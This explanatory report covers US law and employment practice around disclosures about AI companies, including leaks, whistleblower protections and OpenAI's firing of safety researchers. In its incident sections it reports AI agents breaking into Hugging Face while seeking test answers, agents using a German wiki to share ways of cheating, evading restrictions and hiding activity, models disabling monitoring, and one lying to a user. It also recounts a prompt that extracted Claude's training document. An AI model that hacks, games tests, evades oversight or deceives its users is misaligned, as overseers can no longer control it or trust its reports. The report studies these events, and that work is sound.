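In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for his work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not broken the Act, because a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, and an improper purpose does not put permitted ones off limits. The majority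 compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a contract or company policy can close the gate, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

Under the ruling, an engineer at an AI company probably does not commit a computer crime by copying a test report she is entitled to open, though she may still face contract or trade-secret claims. The ruling does not protect an outsider who never had access.

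A newspaper that receives stolen files is in a much stronger legal position than the person who stole them. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), an unknown person had illegally recorded a mobile phone call between the president of a local teachers' union in Pennsylvania and the union's chief negotiator during a pay dispute with the school board. A local opponent of the union found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to the radio host Fred Vopper, who played it on air even though federal wiretap law forbade it. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the First Amendment protected Vopper because he had taken no part in the recording, had obtained the tape lawfully and had broadcast a conversation about a public issue.

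*Bartnicki* does not protect every publisher. Two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately to stress how narrow the ruling was, and the Court declined to say whether it would extend to trade secrets or purely private gossip. A newspaper that prints a company's model designs therefore has less assurance of protection than one that prints evidence of a danger. The ruling does not protect a reporter who supplies a password or otherwise helps with the break-in.

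Courts have applied the same reasoning to hacked files. In 2019 a federal district court in New York dismissed the Democratic National Committee's claims against WikiLeaks, which had published the party's stolen emails but had not taken part in the theft. By this reasoning, BuzzFeed News could probably report Clearview's client list no matter who supplied it, because police use of facial recognition is plainly a public issue. The supplier's legal risk would depend much more on how they got the list.

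### Researchers who report security flaws

Security researchers look for the same weaknesses as intruders but report them to the owner. In 2026, several told The New York Times that bugs had let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications, according to the report reprinted by DT Next. Other flaws would have exposed the company's internal code. The researchers said OpenAI initially disregarded them, but the company says it acted at once.

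Hacktron, the security company that clashed with OpenAI's security chief, broke in with the help of an AI model made by Anthropic. Mohan Pedhapati, one of its researchers, said the hack could have given him full access to OpenAI's Slack, including employees' messages to each other. OpenAI thanked the researchers and paid for the finding, so the flaw was almost certainly real, though the extent of the access is Pedhapati's own claim. The claim is still worrying, because a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging three years earlier and an outsider could apparently do so again.

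The flaw that the Objective-See Foundation reported would also have let an attacker act unseen in a ChatGPT user's browser sessions. OpenAI acknowledged the bug in its public release notes but gave no details, so users who read only the notes would not have known that their entire chat logs had been at risk.

A bug bounty programme permits researchers to test a company's systems within rules the company sets, and access with permission is not an offence under the CFAA. The Times report does not say whether Hacktron stayed within OpenAI's rules. For researchers who work without permission, the main protection is a May 2022 US Justice Department policy against bringing CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing solely to investigate or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. Searching for flaws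 to extort the owner does not qualify.

The policy binds only federal prosecutors. A state can still prosecute under its own law, a company can still sue, and a later administration can withdraw the policy. The policy is also written for security flaws, and prosecutors might not count a safety problem, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, as one.

Testing software on one's own machine carries much less risk. On 2 July 2024 the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito pointed out on X that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations in plain text, where hackers could easily read them. OpenAI had encrypted them by the time Fortune (2024) covered the flaw three days later. Publicizing a flaw before it is fixed can push a company to act, but it also shows attackers where to look, so many researchers first give the company a deadline to fix it.

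### The Anthropic files

In March 2026 Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files through the system it used to publish its website. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that the system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anyone who knew how to query it could retrieve drafts, images and PDFs without logging in. Most of the files were discarded logos and banners, but they included a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not announced.

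Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the material separately. Fortune asked Pauwels to review it and told Anthropic about the exposure on Thursday 26 March. The company closed public access, and Fortune published its stories that evening. Anthropic blamed "human error" and said the files were early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data.

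In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as its most powerful model yet and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company expected a wave of models able to exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic planned to give early access to organisations that could use the model to strengthen their code. After Fortune asked about it, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers and called it "a step change".

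Readers learned that a developer considered its own unreleased model a serious danger to computer security. The draft already had headings and a publication date, so Anthropic probably planned to publish much of this soon. The draft was also promotional, and a claim to be far ahead of every competitor needs test results to support it. The exposure mainly gave the public an earlier warning, in words the company might have softened before publication.

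Days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, as Nolan (2026) reported. About 500,000 lines across roughly 1,900 files became public. Two such mistakes within a week suggest weaknesses in how Anthropic handles confidential material, though neither exposed model weights.

US law on reading files like these is unsettled. In 2022, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, a federal appeals court held that collecting data from web pages open to everyone probably does not violate the CFAA. But LinkedIn's users had chosen to make those pages public, whereas Anthropic had left its drafts open by accident.

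The prosecution of Andrew Auernheimer is a closer match. In 2010 he and an associate obtained about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from an AT&T server, which returned an address to anyone who sent it the right request. Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. It therefore never decided whether requesting data from an unprotected server was a crime.

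*Van Buren* has since made such a prosecution harder, because a server that responds to everyone appears to be open to everyone. The conduct in the Anthropic case was also far more careful. Fortune told the company first, waited until Anthropic had secured the files, and then reported on their contents.

### The Claude "soul document"

In late 2025, Richard Weiss was trying to get Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to print its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. The output sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss generated the response ten more times and got the same text, except for one dropped parenthesis. He concluded that the text came from a document used in training, and posted it on the forum LessWrong.

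Models often invent plausible text, so the repetition made the document more credible but didn't prove it was genuine. In *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, Willison (2025) says he had seen the document earlier but waited for Amanda Askell of Anthropic to confirm it before writing about it. Askell wrote that the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She added that such extractions are not always completely accurate, though most are fairly faithful.

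The recovered text was about 14,000 *tokens* long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes). In it, Anthropic says AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its decision to build it a "calculated bet". It also tells Claude to be sceptical of automated messages that claim special permissions. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* describes the approach as apparently unique in the industry. The document is good evidence of the values Anthropic wanted to instil, but testing is needed to find out how far the model acts on them.

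Askell said that Anthropic already intended to release the full version. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so on 21 January 2026, as a "constitution" of more than 35,000 tokens that anyone may reuse. Weiss's find probably affected when the document was released more than whether it was. It also showed that a developer can disclose a confidential document by training a model on it. Anthropic closed its exposed file store within hours, but a company cannot delete a memorised text from a model already in use. It can only retrain the model or try to block answers that reveal the text.

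Weiss questioned a product that Anthropic offers to the public and entered no restricted system. Under *Van Buren*, that looks like authorised access, although courts have not settled how the CFAA applies to persuading a model to reveal something. The developer's terms of service are a more practical risk for people who probe models. If the terms forbid attempts to extract hidden material or get round safeguards, the company can close the user's account or sue for breach of contract.

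*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) argued that such terms deter independent safety testing, because testers often have to do what a malicious user would do. It asked developers to offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows recognised disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. To keep abusers from claiming the same protection, an independent body such as a university could vet researchers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

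*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept safety problems as well as security bugs, and a centre that would pass reports on to every affected developer. Sharing reports matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

These protections would fit a tester who reports that a model will help with a cyberattack. They fit Weiss less well, since he had found no flaw that put users at risk and went straight to the public with a company's internal text. They also bind only the developers that agree to them, and a company with something to hide has the least reason to agree.

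### Victims and outside investigators

When an AI system damages someone else's property, its developer no longer controls all the evidence. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It had reconstructed their movements from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the matter to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agents ran on.

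On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. They had been looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability, which they were taking with some safeguards deliberately off. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and the next day staff linked them to the break-in. OpenAI might therefore have come forward unprompted, but by then the attack was public and had been reported to law enforcement, which made silence much riskier.

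Hugging Face could also report that safeguards meant to stop attackers had slowed its response to an attack, a problem OpenAI was in no position to notice. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines.

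A victim may generally describe a break-in to its own systems without anyone's permission. The legal position of the developer whose agents broke in is less clear. The CFAA punishes intentional access, and prosecutors would struggle to show intent if nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face or expected them to.

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents when they found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. The wiki's owner had not announced the activity. Seetharaman and Satter reported the findings for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Starting in May, the agents had used the site as a message board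 to share ways of cheating on tasks, getting round OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

The researchers linked the agents to OpenAI because about half the accounts had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", much of the traffic came from Microsoft servers of a type that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees later visited the site repeatedly. The visits were the strongest evidence, since anyone can choose a username and many companies rent Microsoft's servers. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed the incident.

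Reuters could not learn from public pages what OpenAI's managers had known, so it relied on people familiar with the matter, who said that officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish a framework.

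Formal channels had given the public little information by then. Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face attack, he and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, the EU's channel had informed the regulator while everyone else remained unaware.

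The wiki activity made it harder to accept the reassuring explanation that agents attacked Hugging Face because they were being tested on hacking. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, who regarded some of that activity as attempted hacking, told Reuters that rogue behaviour might not be confined to cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disputed that anyone had tried to hack the wiki.

Von Arx and Byrd drew on public pages and server logs, so they ran little risk under the CFAA and needed nothing from OpenAI. External evaluators can see internal records but depend on the company for access. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research see internal records of the Hugging Face attack, but it set the conditions, limited the review to roughly the week of the breach and allowed a few days on site. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Fortune that such groups want to stay on good enough terms with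 a company to keep their access.

Other volunteers soon joined the search and found more sites where agents had gathered, as Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told Reuters that he had counted 18 previously undisclosed sites used between May and July, and that there were almost certainly more. Volunteers can find only what the agents left in public view, not the messages they exchanged inside OpenAI's own systems, which only the company and people it gives access can see.

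## Confidentiality agreements, leak investigations and dismissal

An employer can punish a suspected leaker and deter others without going to court. It writes the contracts its staff sign, owns the laptops and accounts they work on, and often decides when they can sell their shares. In most of the United States, it can also dismiss them without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal.

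### What employees sign

The engineer who worries about test monitoring almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined her company. These agreements usually cover all non-public information she learns at work, and they continue to apply after she leaves. Few distinguish trade secrets, such as a model design, from embarrassing test results. Her company might struggle to persuade a court that a test result deserved protection, but it doesn't need a court's approval to dismiss her for sharing it.

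A *non-disparagement agreement* is a promise not to criticise a company, so it restricts opinions as well as information. An employee bound only by a confidentiality agreement could resign and call her employer reckless, as Jacob Coxon did. A non-disparagement agreement would forbid this, even if everything she said was true and already public. Companies usually ask for this promise when someone leaves, often in return for severance pay.

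AI companies also pay their staff partly in shares or similar units, which *vest*, or become the employee's own, over several years. Coxon gave up her unvested shares, as employees who leave early normally do. Even vested shares can be hard to sell, because a private company's shares don't trade on a stock exchange and employees have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. If the company can exclude someone from that sale, it can leave her with shares she cannot turn into money.

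### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he also said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company in future. The New York Times later valued that equity at about $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo said it made up roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

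On 17 May the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement he had refused to sign. It barred departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose their vested equity. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former researcher who said nothing about OpenAI's safety work was satisfied with it or had signed away the right to complain.

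Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Vox published company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the entity that held staff equity, and these papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. According to other documents, the company had given some departing employees seven days to sign and had resisted when they asked for more time. The documents show that OpenAI routinely used the threat when people left, though Altman's signature does not prove that he read the clauses.

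Within a week of the first Vox report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where those terms were mutual. If the company kept its word, Kokotajlo's refusal did not cost him his equity, though he could not have known that when he refused. He later helped organise an open letter on employees' right to warn the public.

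OpenAI's later statements about the change did not quite match. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told five senators the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees", with no exception, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). By then, whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley's office had asked OpenAI for its past and current agreements, and said at the start of August 2024 that the company had not provided them.

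Anthropic, like OpenAI, had included such terms in some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

The OpenAI episode is good evidence that publicity can get a contract changed quickly. The change required one person willing to lose most of his savings and others willing to leak the documents.

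### How a company looks for a leaker

If a confidential detail appears in the press, the company can check who opened the relevant files, search its own laptops and messaging systems, and interview staff. It needs an employee's cooperation to look at her own phone, but she may fear for her job if she refuses. California law generally bars employers from demanding access to employees' personal accounts and messages. It makes an exception for material the employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, which would probably include a suspected leak.

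Investigators naturally start with people who knew the leaked information and who talk to outsiders. Many safety researchers at AI companies fit that description, because exchanging ideas with independent experts is part of their work. They would therefore come under suspicion more often than other staff even if the company had no wish to silence them.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

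In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation into leaks. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The first reports did not establish what information the company believed the two had shared, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

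In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on how to prepare for AGI. He said he had sent it to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. When he asked what had been confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

He also linked his dismissal to the security memo he had sent to the board. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts his claims that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. Before firing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

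These accounts overlap. Aschenbrenner agrees that he gave the document to outsiders, and if the memo only turned a warning into a dismissal, the document was still part of the reason. They differ on whether the document was confidential and whether the memo counted against him. Office politics may also have contributed. Silicon describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who reportedly played a key role in the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and Transformer noted that Aschenbrenner appeared not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. OpenAI has not published the document or its record of the decision.

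### The argument over monitorability

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in 2026, this time over the design of its models. In late 2024 it had begun releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should keep this written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, open to inspection. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By 2026 Balesni, Korbak and Wang all worked on safety at OpenAI.

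Developers can have a model run its calculations through the same internal layers repeatedly before it writes anything. More of its reasoning then takes place in numbers that people cannot easily read, rather than in words. This might make the model more capable, but it would leave its supervisors with less to check.

The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.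 He also said that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team working with METR. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help interpret the logs. Korbak said he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

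Greenblatt was now in two conversations with OpenAI staff, one to campaign for an industry-wide limit on model designs and the other to help investigate an incident under METR's agreement with the company. OpenAI might have approved both, but approval for one would not automatically have covered the other.

### From the Astra article to the dismissals

On 1 September 2026, days after METR published its report, the technology news site The Information reported that a new technique made Astra, OpenAI's newest model, more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he shared the worry that companies might race to build models nobody could monitor.

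On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published questions for OpenAI, including whether "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in Astra would affect oversight of its agents. The article may have prompted that question. The same letter said OpenAI had already acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor, so the company was open about the main safety concern. The secret was the design that caused it, which could also be useful to competitors.

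Within weeks of the article, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Security officers called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators thought Greenblatt had passed on the secret, and wanted to read the Signal messages the three had exchanged with him. They found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

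The Wall Street Journal broke the news that day. OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to the company's safety committees. They denied being The Information's source and said they had acted "within the working norms of the time" (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, honour its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field.

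OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed that preserving monitorability needed a commitment from the whole industry, and said they were completing contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints the reply in full.

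### What each side says about the three researchers

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI explained his dismissal orally and put nothing in writing. Balesni described his exit call on X, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has said very little about any of the three researchers individually.

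| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and he believes his warnings about monitorability were the real reason | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the only reason for the firings |
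| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared company secrets, and OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt | The same comment about Signal, and nothing specific to him |
| Jasmine Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with the access itself |

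Wang's case is the hardest to follow. She had received access to the executive's email for recruiting work. If OpenAI did not object to the access, it has not said whether it objected to how she used it or to something else.

Nobody disputes that the dismissals followed a leak investigation, that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, or that Balesni and Korbak used Signal for work conversations. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR has since hired him.

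Outsiders cannot check who The Information's source was, what the researchers wrote in the messages that disappeared, exactly what OpenAI allowed Balesni to share, or what its policy said about Signal at the time. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found "a pattern of misconduct" but did not describe it. It may have good reasons for withholding details, which could expose the secret it was trying to protect or other employees' private affairs, but without them the accusation is weak evidence. Although the researchers have jobs and reputations to defend, their denials are somewhat stronger evidence because they are specific, and OpenAI could contradict them if it had proof and chose to release it.

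### Why the motive is hard to prove

Laws against retaliation depend on why an employer acted, and an employer can have several reasons at once. OpenAI might have fired the researchers for a real breach, used a minor breach as a pretext to remove critics, or made an honest mistake. Balesni said in late October that part of him hoped it was the last, a bad investigation mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

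The timing fits more than one of these explanations. The three had argued about monitorability for months in front of the chief scientist, and OpenAI dismissed them only after a leak, which makes it less likely that their opinions alone were the cause. But if OpenAI had grown tired of them, a leak investigation would also have been a convenient occasion to dismiss them.

The case for retaliation depends partly on how OpenAI treated other people who broke the same rules. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. The case would be much stronger if colleagues who used them in the same way, but never criticised the company's plans, kept their jobs, and weaker if OpenAI fired them too. Investigators questioned other staff, but there is no public account of what was on their phones or what happened to them.

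OpenAI could reasonably suspect employees whose messages with a suspected leaker had disappeared, especially if its rules required them to use approved systems. But deletion does not show what the messages said. The researchers might have deleted them to hide a leak or to protect confidential conversations from hackers, and they can no longer use the messages to clear themselves.

OpenAI's public agreement with the researchers is weak evidence about its motive. It shows that their opinion was respectable inside the company, but managers may still have disliked the way they pressed it or been unwilling to accept its commercial cost. The researchers may also have been right about the danger and still have mishandled information. OpenAI later disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. Those cases support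 the researchers' concern about oversight, but they are not evidence of what was on the researchers' phones.

A lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce its policies, its investigation file and the messages between the managers who made the decision. None of the three is publicly known to have sued. Engadget wrote that the dismissals had caught lawmakers' attention, but OpenAI is not known to have answered any formal questions from Congress about them.

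The dismissals could silence other employees whatever the motive. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in it, but the fear would be reasonable. Someone who hears that OpenAI fired three people for breaking information rules, but not how they broke them, cannot tell which conversations are safe.

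### When a conversation with an evaluator becomes a leak

An engineer may be allowed to give METR a test record as part of her job, but she would be leaking if she gave the same record to a friend at another nonprofit. Authorisation can depend on the person, the subject, the purpose and the channel, and a conversation that meets some of these conditions can still be unauthorised. According to the account OpenAI gave him, Korbak was talking to an approved organisation in an unapproved way.

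The law gives companies no standard rule to follow. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report it. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose any limits on access.

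Anthropic announced its own terms for independent evaluators on 15 October, two weeks after the OpenAI dismissals. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should get deep access to confidential information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's staff may tell them what they would tell a colleague working on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged conversations and model architecture.

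Under these terms, an Anthropic engineer worried about poor monitoring would know that she could raise it with METR without a manager's permission, and she would not have to guess whether METR counted as an outsider. METR is therefore a useful additional channel, though the announcement does not establish what would happen to an employee who misjudged an exception in good faith.

The exception for architecture covers the subject that divided OpenAI. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, although METR keeps its Anthropic team's work separate even from other METR researchers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architecture, after internal approval, when the issue really warrants it. But a researcher who thinks a new design will make a model impossible to monitor would need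 that approval before explaining why, perhaps from managers who support the design. She could still tell METR that a model's written reasoning had become less informative, but METR might have to judge the cause without seeing the design.

The terms also limit what reaches the public. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is an early example. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the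 important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

When findings are redacted from METR's published report, readers must take more of its reasoning on trust. An Anthropic employee can discuss a finding freely with METR, see it redacted from the report, and face dismissal if she then gives it to a reporter.

OpenAI kept working with outside evaluators after the dismissals. On 22 October it announced a pilot in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tested its internal monitoring of AI agents. According to METR, they found several new weaknesses in three weeks. The pilot counts against the fired researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its relationship with METR, although OpenAI redacted some findings and the work may have begun before the dismissals.

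These rules also matter to Congress. When Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI about its cybersecurity incidents in August 2026, the company's reply referred him to METR's and Redwood's assessments, among other material. Representative Casar's office (2026) called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he wanted. If companies answer lawmakers by referring them to evaluators' work, what staff dare to tell evaluators affects what lawmakers can learn.

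Korbak has asked companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules would need to specify the approved people and channels, who can authorise sharing a model's design, and what happens after an honest mistake. They would protect employees from accidental breaches, but also make it easier for a company to show that a breach was deliberate.

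## United States law: what is protected and what is punishable

An American company usually breaks no law by firing an employee for giving a safety document to an outsider, unless a specific statute protects the disclosure. The First Amendment doesn't prevent the firing, because it restricts the government rather than private employers. Most whistleblower laws that could help an AI developer's staff specify who may receive their reports, and journalists are rarely included.

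Suppose the engineer who worries about test monitoring works in California for a large frontier developer and has a copy of a test report. The report shows that a model left its test environment twice in a week when nobody was running the monitoring promised in the company's published safety framework. It is evidence of both a danger and a broken legal duty, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Her legal position depends on whether she gives the report to the state attorney general, a lawyer, an external evaluator or a newspaper.

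These are the main laws that could protect people in her line of work from retaliation:

| Law | Who it covers | What they may disclose | Protected recipients | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1107.1 | Frontier developers' employees who handle critical safety risks | A catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | Court orders, legal fees, California's general remedies |
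| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | All employees | A suspected violation of law | Government agencies, public inquiries, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | A suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, legislatures, courts, public agencies | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
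| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of public companies and their contractors | Several kinds of fraud, or a breach of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A violation of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private employees, but not supervisors or contractors | Pay and working conditions, when they act with or for colleagues | Anyone, including the press, within limits | Reinstatement, back pay |
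| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal civilian employees | A violation of law, serious mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger | Anyone, including the press, unless a statute or secrecy order forbids it | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |

### California and New York

SB 53 added section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. In the text FindLaw publishes, the recipients of protected disclosures do not include journalists, external evaluators, state legislators or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives incident reports under the same Act. The section's wording would not cover an employee who warned the office about a catastrophic risk without alleging that a law was broken, although a court might hesitate to read it so strictly.

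Protection is fairly strong for a report to a listed recipient. If the engineer goes to the Attorney General and then loses her job, she must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This rule matters when an employer has several possible motives, as in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. But an employee can use it only after showing that she made a protected report.

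An employee who sues over retaliation can ask a judge for a temporary order against it while the case continues. The judge has to consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees out of reporting, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing.

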